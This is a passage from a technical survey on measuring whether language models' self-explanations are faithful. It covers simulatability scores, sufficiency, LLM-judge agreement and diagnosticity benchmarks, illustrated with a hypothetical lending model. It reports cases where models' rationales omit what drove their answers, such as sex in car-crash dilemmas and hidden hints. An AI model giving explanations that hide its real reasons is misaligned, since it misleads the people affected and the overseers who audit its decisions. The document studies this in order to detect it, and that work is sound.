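Early studies used human observers, and they had to deal with label leakage. If observers predict the same answer that the rationale explains, a sentence such as "her record is too weak to approve" gives it away, whether or not it states the real reason. Hase, Zhang and colleagues addressed this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). Later studies mostly ask about a different input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual two phases. For an input $x$, the model's answer $y$, its explanation $e$ and a counterfactual $x_{\text{cf}}$, a predictor $P$ guesses the model's answer to $x_{\text{cf}}$ twice:

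$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}}).$$

Any improvement from the first guess to the second is due to the explanation. Without the first guess as a baseline, the score would also include answers the predictor could have worked out alone.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, automated the test by using GPT-4 as the predictor. They wrote yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. They chose questions without objective answers because, on a calculus problem for example, an explanation that merely taught calculus would help GPT-4 predict a competent model's answer. For each test question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and, in some conditions, an explanation of each answer. It never saw an explanation for the test question itself, which rules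 out label leakage. The score is the average KL divergence between the model's probability of "yes" and GPT-4's prediction of it, so lower is better.

| What GPT-4 saw besides the ten answers | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own rationales | 0.10 | 0.10 |
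| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients, another way of scoring words | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method consistently beat the control without explanations. Rationales made predictions of Vicuna slightly worse, but almost all of that decline came from one topic, where the prediction error rose from 0.12 to 0.27. Mills and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted better when they gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it could use good explanations. However, both models being predicted were small, and the control was hard to beat because it already included ten examples of the model's behavior.

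### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches a more favourable conclusion with newer models and an easier control, in which the predictor sees only one of the model's answers. Its researchers wanted a test that, unlike hint tests, would still work on stronger models. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), divides the improvement in the predictor's accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

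$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictor is always right once it has the explanation, 0 means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative score means the explanation makes predictions worse.

The same gain in accuracy produces a higher NSG when the baseline is higher. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, NSG is $0.08/0.30 \approx 27\%$, but if they raise it from 0.90 to 0.98, NSG is $0.08/0.10 = 80\%$ because they remove most of the remaining errors. A high baseline also makes the score unstable, since one more point of accuracy adds about 3 points to NSG in the first case and 10 in the second.

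The researchers tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets consist of records in a fixed format, for example on heart disease, income or employees who might resign. The model predicts one outcome, such as whether the employee will leave. Each counterfactual in these six is another record from the same dataset that differs from the original in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars and needed its own method for counterfactuals. Five further language-model set-ups served as predictors, and some ran models that were also being tested.

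| Model | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Qwen 3 0.6B and Gemma 3 4B are at opposite ends of the range for all 18 models. Normalising can reverse a ranking, as it does for the Gemini models. Explanations from Gemini 3 Pro improved accuracy by more points, but Gemini 3 Flash has the higher NSG because its baseline was higher. The margins of error overlap, so neither ranking is secure.

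NSG also depends on the predictor. With Qwen3-32B, explanations raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. With Gemini 3 Flash, they raised it from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. The five predictors ranked the 18 models in a broadly similar order, so comparisons between models are safer than any single NSG. A lender that reports an NSG should name the predictors and give their accuracy with and without explanations.

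Averages also obscure poor results on particular tasks. Mean NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the Moral Machines dilemmas, where all the Gemma models scored below zero. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −30.4%, meaning that predictors did better without its explanations. In a smaller trial on questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 9.4% and 2.9%. These low scores are a concern for anyone who wants to use NSG to look for discrimination, although the datasets differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

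A high NSG is not evidence that a model makes good decisions. The largest Gemma model had a slightly higher NSG than GPT-5.2, but it was less accurate on the six datasets with known outcomes. It was right about 50% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve on questions with two possible answers, while GPT-5.2 was right about 67% of the time.

### Rationales that mislead every predictor

In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could either continue into a barrier, killing four men inside the car, or swerve, killing four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models chose the option that killed the men in both versions, and neither model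 gave sex as a reason in its explanation.

The researchers call a case "highly misleading" when all five predictors are wrong after seeing the explanation. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The term is slightly too strong, because the count includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation. Some cases may also be noise, as each model answered each question only once. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%. Roughly 6% of the model's answers were therefore unpredictable, while 7.4% of its cases were highly misleading. The unpredictable answers may not be the same cases as the misleading ones, but rerunning the model on the misleading cases would show how many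 are noise.

They also checked which features tended to differ in the misleading cases. In the income data, a difference in education made a misleading case up to 1.6 times as likely, while differences in race and sex had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that these failures mostly reflect the difficulty of describing complicated judgments, not an attempt to hide social bias. The result is weaker evidence about bias than it sounds, because if race rarely changes an answer, an explanation that never mentions race will rarely mislead anyone, but it will still omit the reason in the few cases where race was decisive.

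One of their own examples could be such a case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned over $50,000, and that a Black, divorced executive with otherwise identical details did not. Its explanation of the first answer mentioned neither race nor marital status. The explanation therefore left something out, but because both features changed, the pair doesn't show which one.

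### From better predictions to real reasons

Mills and colleagues point out that a fully faithful and complete explanation would allow accurate predictions. But an explanation that improves predictions isn't necessarily faithful, because the improvement could have other causes.

One possible cause is that any sensible explanation helps. To check this, the NSG paper replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

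| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Predictions were more accurate with models' own explanations than with swapped ones in every family, by a statistically significant 1.7 to 4.3 points. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her employer. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed that her pay and position were low for her age and education. When the researchers changed her description to include a postgraduate degree and a longer time at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors predicted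 both responses correctly from the models' own explanations, but all five were wrong when the explanations were swapped.

But around nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that hadn't produced the answer. A high NSG is therefore weak evidence that a rationale describes the model that wrote it. The remaining gain may not all come from generic content, since models that agree on an answer may also share reasons for it. An auditor would do better to report the margin over substitute explanations, which is much smaller.

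Even that margin may not come from self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models' explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior". The substitutes can't establish this, because each came from a model that was explaining its own answer and hadn't studied the model under test. An outsider who had queried that model a thousand times might have explained it better. A model may also have general views about why people leave jobs that shape both its explanation and its answers to similar questions. It could then state those views without knowing what produced this particular answer. To test this, one could give the same model the question and its answer in a new session, ask for an explanation, and see whether predictors do as well with that text.

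Explanations also reduce a bias in the predictors. When the model's answer had stayed the same, predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. The researchers count this in favour of explanations, but a firm argument for the original answer might have this effect even if its reasons were invented.

A rationale can also predict well by citing something that is only correlated with the real cause. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not housing status, and nearly everyone in postcode A rents while nearly everyone in postcode B owns a home. The rationale "she has a short employment history and rents" could then predict the model's decisions almost perfectly on real applications, even though changing "rents" to "owns" in her file would not change the decision. Counterfactuals drawn from real data are realistic, but they preserve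 correlations like this one. Artificial edits can separate the two factors but may produce unrealistic applications.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) avoids these difficulties by interpreting simulatability more modestly, as a measure of how useful explanations are. Under this interpretation, NSG is evidence that a rationale predicts other answers, but not that the reasons it gives are the real ones. NSG's diagnosticity, its tendency to score faithful rationales above unfaithful ones, must be tested separately, on models whose reasons are known.

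For the Qwen models, the researchers also compared chains of thought with explanations written for users. The user explanations had a higher NSG, perhaps because they were much shorter (135 words on average, against 722) and the models were asked to give the important factors. A lender that chose between the two by NSG might therefore keep the refusal letter and discard the chain of thought, even if only the chain of thought mentioned the postcode.

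### Choosing the counterfactuals

The researchers let whoever runs the test choose the counterfactuals, but warn of three mistakes. Changing one feature at a time misses combinations. Artificial changes can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A counterfactual that is too remote tests general knowledge. In an example from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the predictor must guess whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation could be perfectly faithful and still not help the predictor. Consistent with this, NSG fell as the permitted number of differences rose from one to five.

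The loan case shows how much depends on the choice. Take ten altered files. In five of them the applicant has six years in her job, and in the other five only an irrelevant detail has changed. Someone who trusts the rationale will predict five approvals and five refusals, and be right each time. If she would have got six right without it, NSG is 100%. Now replace the five irrelevant changes with a move to postcode B. The rationale still implies refusals, but the model approves them all, so she gets only five right. With the same baseline of six, NSG is

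$$\frac{0.5 - 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = -25\%.$$

The rationale hasn't changed, and neither has the model.

Testing the rationale on a random sample of real applications would not reliably reveal the omission. If only 5% of them combine short employment with postcode B, the rationale predicts 95% of answers correctly and its NSG is 87.5%. The applicants affected by the omission are too few to lower the average much.

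*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) turns this into a theorem. Suppose that an explanation simplifies the model and does almost as well as the model on the usual inputs $P$, with losses that differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$. On some unusual group of inputs $A$, its loss exceeds the model's by $\delta$. Now draw a share $\lambda$ of the test inputs from that group:

$$\widetilde{P} = (1-\lambda)P + \lambda P(\cdot \mid A), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\Delta + \varepsilon_0}{\delta}.$$

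On this mixture, the explanation's loss exceeds the model's by at least $\Delta$. In the loan case, $A$ is the group with short employment and postcode B. The loss is the share of wrong predictions, so $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$. To make the rationale wrong at least half the time, an auditor needs $\lambda = 0.55$, which means that 55% of the test files come from that group. An auditor who already suspects the postcode can easily arrange this, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find the group.

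### Sufficiency depends on which inputs are possible

Under a common definition, an explanation is sufficient if every input it fits gets the same answer. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proves that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on the distribution of inputs. A version listed for ICML is titled *Sufficiency is Relative*. In the loan case, if everyone with 14 months in the job lives in postcode A, the model refuses them all, so "short employment history" is a sufficient explanation. If half of them live in postcode B, the same explanation fits as many approvals as refusals, so it is no longer sufficient.

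A sufficiency score therefore means little without a description of the inputs. Free text has no obvious list of possible inputs, so Nguyen and colleagues have the language model itself write alternative inputs that fit its explanation, which their metric, SCSuff, uses to measure sufficiency. They report that explanations are generally insufficient, that scores are only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy, and that SCSuff agrees with targeted edits where such edits are possible. The weakness for a lender is that the applicants the model generates may differ from the real ones. If it rarely generates one in postcode B, the loan rationale could score well.

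Sufficiency may be impossible for extractive rationales. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that labels the review "great" positive and the review "not great" negative. Any words quoted from the first review also occur in the second, so no quotation can guarantee the positive label. They prove that every input has a sufficient explanation if and only if no input is contained in another with a different label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined violate this condition.

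In lending, whether the problem arises depends on the format of the application. If the form has fixed fields, no completed form contains another, so quoting the whole form is always sufficient, though useless as an explanation. In a free-text application, "She has a steady income" could also be the start of "She has a steady income until her contract ends in March", so even quoting the whole text may not be sufficient. A low score on such texts may reflect the task more than the rationale. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) adds that scores depend on how strongly the experimenter alters the input, and should be read relative to the change tested.

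### Judging a rationale by its use

Herrewijnen and colleagues' 2026 position paper proposes giving more weight to actionability, or how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They think that models' explanations of themselves are highly plausible and can be very useful, even though their faithfulness is questionable. For example, a model could put the output of a more faithful but technical method into plain language. It could present a doctor with evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. Or several models could argue different sides of a question before a group decides.

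The doctor's case is persuasive because she can check each argument against the patient's records, whether or not those arguments produced any answer inside the model. Usefulness is also easier to observe than faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest experiments that compare people's accuracy, speed and harmful overrides with and without explanations, though they have not run any. They say actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it.

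The lender's situation is different because the model has already made its decision, and the letter is presented as an explanation of it. The letter would score well on actionability alone, because an applicant who reads it, stays in her job and applies again after six years will get the loan. It may also help a credit officer handle appeals faster.

A regulator who accepted this standard would lose the means to object. The applicant learns from the letter how to get a loan, but not that someone in postcode B with the same 14 months would already have one. She can't challenge a reason she has never seen, and the regulator can't tell from the letters whether the lender treats similar people alike. The letters could do well on every measure in a trial of usefulness even if postcode still determined which applicants had to wait.

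## Checking whether graders and metrics agree

Every score described so far depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the rationale itself, such as which run of the model to grade and which grader to use. The lender can find out how much these choices matter by changing one thing at a time:

| Check | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the generation | The application, the grader and the metric | The rationale, because the lender's model runs again |
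| Repeat the grading | The rationale, the grader and the metric | The grading run, or details that should not matter, such as the order of the questions |
| Change the grader | The rationale and the property to grade | The person, program or model that grades it |
| Change the metric | The rationale | The test that produces the score |

The order matters because variation at one step carries over into later steps. For example, an inconsistent LLM judge will disagree even with a second judge that applies the same standard.

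### Repeating the generation and the grading

Suppose a judge marks the loan rationale from one to five, ten times over, and the marks have a variance of 0.16. The lender then runs its own model on the same file ten times and has the judge mark each new rationale once. These marks have a variance of 0.52. Subtracting the first figure leaves 0.36 as an estimate of how much the rationales themselves vary. If the lender averages the marks of $m$ rationales, each graded $r$ times, the standard error of the average is

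$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36}{m} + \frac{0.16}{mr}}.$$

Grading ten rationales once each gives a standard error of 0.23, compared with 0.61 for grading one rationale ten times. If some of the runs approve the loan, the lender should report how many, because an average over rationales for opposite decisions means little.

Repeating the grading can make a judge look more reliable than it is, because researchers often run judges at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable output, so the marks will barely vary. A harder test changes details of the grading prompt that should not affect the result. Dussert (2026) did this in *Who judges the judges?* with GOVLLM, an open-source tool in which small language models check a chatbot's responses against European rules on AI and data protection. The test set has 49 prompts and responses, each with the expected yes-or-no answers to four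 questions. Four judges, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, answered the questions in three different orders.

On data privacy, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini matched 77.5% of the expected answers in the original order, 82.5% in reverse order and 52.5% in a mixed order. The 25-point fall from the original to the mixed order means that at least ten of the 40 answers across the ten privacy cases changed, although the texts had not. Dussert ran each order only once, so some of the fall could be variation that would also appear if the same order were repeated. The sample is also too small to predict the size of the effect on other texts.

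### Three graders on the same answers

For *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Richard Young collected 10,276 cases in which a planted hint had changed a model's answer to the hinted one. They came from 12 open-weight models with between 7 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Young then had three graders decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

- a program that searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", which passed 74.4% of the texts;
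- a pipeline that runs the same search and then puts any text without a match to a vote of three language models, which passed 82.6%;
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and which passed 69.7%.

For DeepSeek-R1, whose 39% acknowledgement rate was mentioned earlier, the pipeline gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%. The 39% came from a different prompt and a different version of the model, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures.

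The graders apply different standards. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that a professor suggested answer B, works through the chemistry, and says it also arrives at B. The pattern search passes this text because it mentions the hint. Sonnet fails it because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's reading seems closer to what a reader needs to know, since the model had given a different answer before it saw the hint.

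The same difference would matter to the lender. A refusal letter might say, "The applicant lives in postcode A. Her 14 months in the job are too short to show a stable income." This letter would pass a search for the word "postcode", but the applicant would not learn from it that her postcode counted against her. The lender should therefore grade refusal letters by the stricter standard. A search for mentions is still an easy way to find letters that do not refer to the postcode. Like any text score, neither standard can show what influenced the model.

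### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two graders that each pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention to the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a text, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Young's results for sycophancy hints, in which someone such as a professor suggests an answer, were:

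| | Sonnet passes | Sonnet fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline passes | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline fails | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The graders agree on 1,095 + 54 cases, so $p_o = 1{,}149/2{,}034 = 0.565$. By chance they would agree on

$$p_e = \frac{1{,}978}{2{,}034} \times \frac{1{,}097}{2{,}034} + \frac{56}{2{,}034} \times \frac{937}{2{,}034} = 0.537,$$

and therefore

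$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06.$$

The four cells suggest that, on these hints, Sonnet behaves like a stricter version of the pipeline rather than responding to something unrelated. Sonnet failed 54 of the 56 texts that the pipeline failed, compared with about 26 expected by chance. Because the pipeline failed so few texts and Sonnet so many, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064 even if Sonnet had failed all 56.

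The pattern is less clear for the other types of hint. Consistency hints state that the model gave a certain answer earlier, and metadata hints contain an answer in the data attached to the question. Unethical hints contain an answer that someone obtained improperly, and grader hints contain one in the code that will mark the response.

| Hint | Pipeline pass rate | Sonnet pass rate | Only the pipeline passes | Only Sonnet passes | Kappa |
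|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

On grader hints, the two pass rates are within three points of each other, but the graders disagree on 543 of 2,829 texts (19%). Graders with similar pass rates can therefore still disagree on many individual cases, which matters if the lender uses the score to decide which letters to withhold.

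Young's explanation, that the graders measure different constructs, fits the sycophancy results well. But if Sonnet were only applying a stricter standard, it would almost never pass a text that the pipeline fails, and on grader hints it did so 230 times. On metadata hints it was the more lenient grader overall. In one example, Sonnet treats a phrase about the "expected format" as an implicit reference to the hint, which the pattern search misses. A human reader would have to judge whether that reading is perceptive or too generous. The study used no human labels, so it can't establish which grader is right. The lender could have people label a sample from each of the four cells, including the two in which its graders agree.

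The published figures for the pattern search are inconsistent. When weighted by the number of cases, its pass rates for the 12 models average about 74.5%, which matches the stated total, but its rates for the five hint types average about 82%. The pipeline and Sonnet figures average to their stated totals both ways, so the comparison between those two is sound. It is unclear how much the three voting models add to the pattern search, because the gain is about eight points by the model figures and less than one point by the hint-type figures.

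### Rankings that change with the grader

Young's graders disagreed on the order of the models as well as on the absolute rates, which matters to someone choosing between models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B came ninth under the pipeline, with 71.9%, and third under Sonnet, with 81.0%. Each rate is based on about 1,000 cases or more, so sampling error cannot explain why these two models switched order. The rank correlation between the two graders' orders was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.90, which is wide because there were only 12 models.

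Some of the reversal may come from differences in which types of hint changed each model's answers. The study counts only the questions on which a hint changed the answer, so a model whose answers changed mostly in response to sycophancy hints would see its score fall far more under Sonnet than one whose answers changed mostly in response to grader hints. Comparing models separately on each type of hint would remove this effect.

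The study also left out the first of the four checks. Young generated the answers at temperature 0 with one fixed random seed, so the results do not show how much the rates or rankings would change if the models were run again.

### Two metrics on the same rationales

Changing the metric can matter more than changing the grader. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) applied two published faithfulness metrics to the same post-hoc rationales from four models. The first, a composite, averages three checks. In the first check, the model writes questions based on its rationale and then says whether the rationale answers them. In the second, the model rewrites the rationale to support a different answer, and the researchers see whether its answer changes when it reads the new version. In the third, the model names the words that mattered most, and the researchers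 delete them to see whether it recognises that too little information remains. The other metric is an edit test, in which the model changes its rationale as little as possible to support a different answer. The rationale passes if the model gives that answer after reading the altered text.

The edit test is nearly the same as one of the three checks in the composite, so some agreement is expected. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the two metrics disagreed on 48.3% of rationales. Across the four models, 417 of 1,240 rationales passed only the composite and 182 passed only the edit test. The paper does not report how many of the other 641 passed both and how many failed both, but kappa would be highest if they split evenly, and would then be only about 0.07.

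Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers turned the composite into a pass or a fail. They set the pass mark at the 75th percentile for each model and dataset, so that roughly the top quarter would pass. If the edit test passed 60% of the same rationales, the two metrics would disagree on at least 35% of them, even if they ranked every rationale identically. For Llama 3.3 70B, far more than the intended quarter must have passed the composite, because 131 of 310 rationales (42%) passed it and failed the edit test. Tied scores at the pass mark could explain this. Comparing the composite's raw scores for rationales that pass and fail the edit test would avoid the problem.

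A constant correction would not reconcile the metrics, because they can disagree in opposite directions for different models on the same dataset. On a sarcasm detection task, 83 of Mistral 7B's rationales passed only the composite and 5 passed only the edit test. For Llama 3.1 8B, 16 passed only the composite and 83 passed only the edit test. These counts, reported by Dhaini and colleagues, contradict their description of the direction of disagreement as consistent across models within each dataset.

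The choice of metric also affected accuracy when the researchers used the highest-scoring rationales as worked examples in prompts for school mathematics problems. Compared with random selection, choosing by the composite raised average accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, while choosing by the edit test lowered it by 0.3. That does not make the composite a better measure of faithfulness, because a rationale can be a helpful example without describing how the model reached its answer. Both metrics also depend on how the model responds when it reads a rationale, so they partly measure how persuasive the text is, and the loan rationale could pass both without mentioning the postcode.

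### When graders agree and are wrong

High agreement would be reassuring if graders made their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

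$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

For the nine judges, $\bar{\phi}$ was 0.391, which gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking for a chain of thought lowered it to 1.94.

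Some of these errors are debatable because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. Where only a slim majority of people chose the "correct" answer, nine models that chose another may not really have been wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

More recent models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker judges can raise the number of independent votes without making the verdict more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 models was worth 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three.

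Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. If ten judges each assess the same 100 pairs of responses, the lender has 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. In one such example, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference when they treated every vote as independent ($z = 2.03$), but not when they treated each pair as one observation ($z = 1.52$). On one type of task, the two methods disagreed in this way in 28% of the samples they drew. A lender comparing the rationales of two models should therefore average the judges' marks for each application before running a significance test.

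Using judges from different companies may help less than expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that an auditor built on the same model family as the system it audits will tend to miss the same faults. In their mathematical model, adding more such auditors can't reduce the chance of a miss below the chance that a shared component misleads them all. That is a good reason not to let the lender's model grade its own letters. But in Kohli's panel, judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

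None of these judges graded rationales, so the lender should not assume that its own judges will show the same correlations. The correlations may well be higher, because judges that read only the file and the letter will all miss the postcode.

GOVLLM gives a simpler example of agreement without accuracy. Dussert points out that a judge that marks every response as compliant is perfectly reliable and entirely invalid. Two such judges would agree on every case, but kappa would be undefined because the agreement expected by chance would also be 100%. Mistral 7B may have been close to such a judge. Its stated reasons matched its scores 92.7% of the time in a separate benchmark, but on the 49 annotated cases it gave the expected answer to only 51.5% of the yes-or-no questions, which is about chance level. Its accuracy on each of the five topics was also identical in all three question orders.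 A judge that gave the same answer to every question would produce that pattern, though other explanations are possible.

Averaging the four GOVLLM judges gave 61.8% agreement with the expected answers, lower than the best single judge's 69.1%. Assigning each topic to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%, but Dussert chose and tested the assignments on the same 49 cases, which probably inflates the result. The expected answers also still need expert validation. Even so, finding the topics on which a judge is weak requires some labelled cases.

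Disagreement is still useful for finding difficult cases. Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous but 63.1% when it was not. Dussert proposes sending cases with high disagreement to a person. The lender could do the same with its letters, as long as it also checks a random sample of the letters every judge passed.

### What to report

Young recommends reporting the exact grading method and a range across graders instead of a single rate. "Between 69.7% and 82.6%, depending on the grader" is more informative than either figure alone. The range is not a confidence interval, and a fourth grader's rate could easily fall outside it. Grading all 10,276 texts with Sonnet cost $48.99, so cost is rarely a good reason to use only one grader.

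Papers should report the full grading prompt with the range, because "does the text mention the postcode?" and "does the text give the postcode as a reason?" are different questions. They should also give the judge's exact version and settings, the order of any questions and any rule for combining votes. For each pair of graders, the four cells of the pass/fail table are worth publishing as well as kappa, since kappa alone would not show that Sonnet failed nearly every sycophancy case that the pipeline failed.

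Results also need to be broken down by type of case. Young's overall gap of 12.9 points combines 43.4 points on sycophancy hints with 2.9 on grader hints, and a different mix of hints would have produced a different overall gap with the same graders. The lender could report separate rates for letters in which the postcode, the length of employment or a missing document changed the decision, with the number of letters in each group.

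## Testing a proxy on models whose reasons are known

Graders can agree and still be wrong, so the lender needs rationales it already knows to be true or false to check whether the proxy scores the true ones higher. Ordinary rationales don't come with these labels, so researchers plant a reason in a model, or find a task where the answer reveals the reason, and then run the proxy on true and false accounts of that reason.

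### Two models with the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava alter facts that a model has learned, so that the reason for its answer is known. For example, they alter one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The rationale "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first copy but not to the second, although it is false about Rihanna.

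The quantity they compute is diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a faithful rationale above an unfaithful one. Let $Z$ be a set of such pairs, in which $u_i$ is the rationale that is true of model $M$ and $v_i$ the one that is true of the other copy. If $F$ is the metric's score, then

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(u_i, v_i) \in Z} \mathbb{1}\big(F(u_i; M) > F(v_i; M)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A perfect metric scores 1, and one that ranks each pair at random scores about 0.5. Earlier work on scores for individual words had used random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Random text would be too easy to spot, so the edited copies supply a fluent rationale that happens to belong to a different model.

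The benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | Example question | One copy | The other copy | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact check | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to which country? | Both cities are capitals | One of them is only a city | France |
| Object counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | Grape and kiwifruit are | Countertop and kiwifruit are | 2 |
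| Multi-hop reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? | Khan had 7 children, Caesar 3 | Khan had 11 children, Caesar 3 | Yes |

In the main experiments, the researchers make each edit by adding a line with the new fact to the prompt, and they keep that line unchanged while running the metrics. They supply the rationales themselves because a rationale written by the model might not mention the new fact. The models are Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, both small by current standards.

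Some proxies don't fit this design. An early version of the paper included the insertion test, but the later version drops it because the model has to write a new rationale after every insertion, and the new rationale has no label. The paper also excludes metrics that are defined only for a whole dataset, such as the correlation between mentions and effects. That leaves simulatability, CC-SHAP and the four edits to a chain of thought.

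### How a tie counts

The formula above gives no credit when a metric scores both rationales alike. This makes little difference to a metric with finely graded scores, but it can ruin one that returns only "faithful" or "unfaithful". Take ten pairs and three metrics:

| Metric | Pairs ranked correctly | Ties | Pairs ranked wrongly | No credit for ties | Half a point for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
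| Yes/no, same verdict every time | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes/no, separates two pairs | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Graded, ranks at random | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

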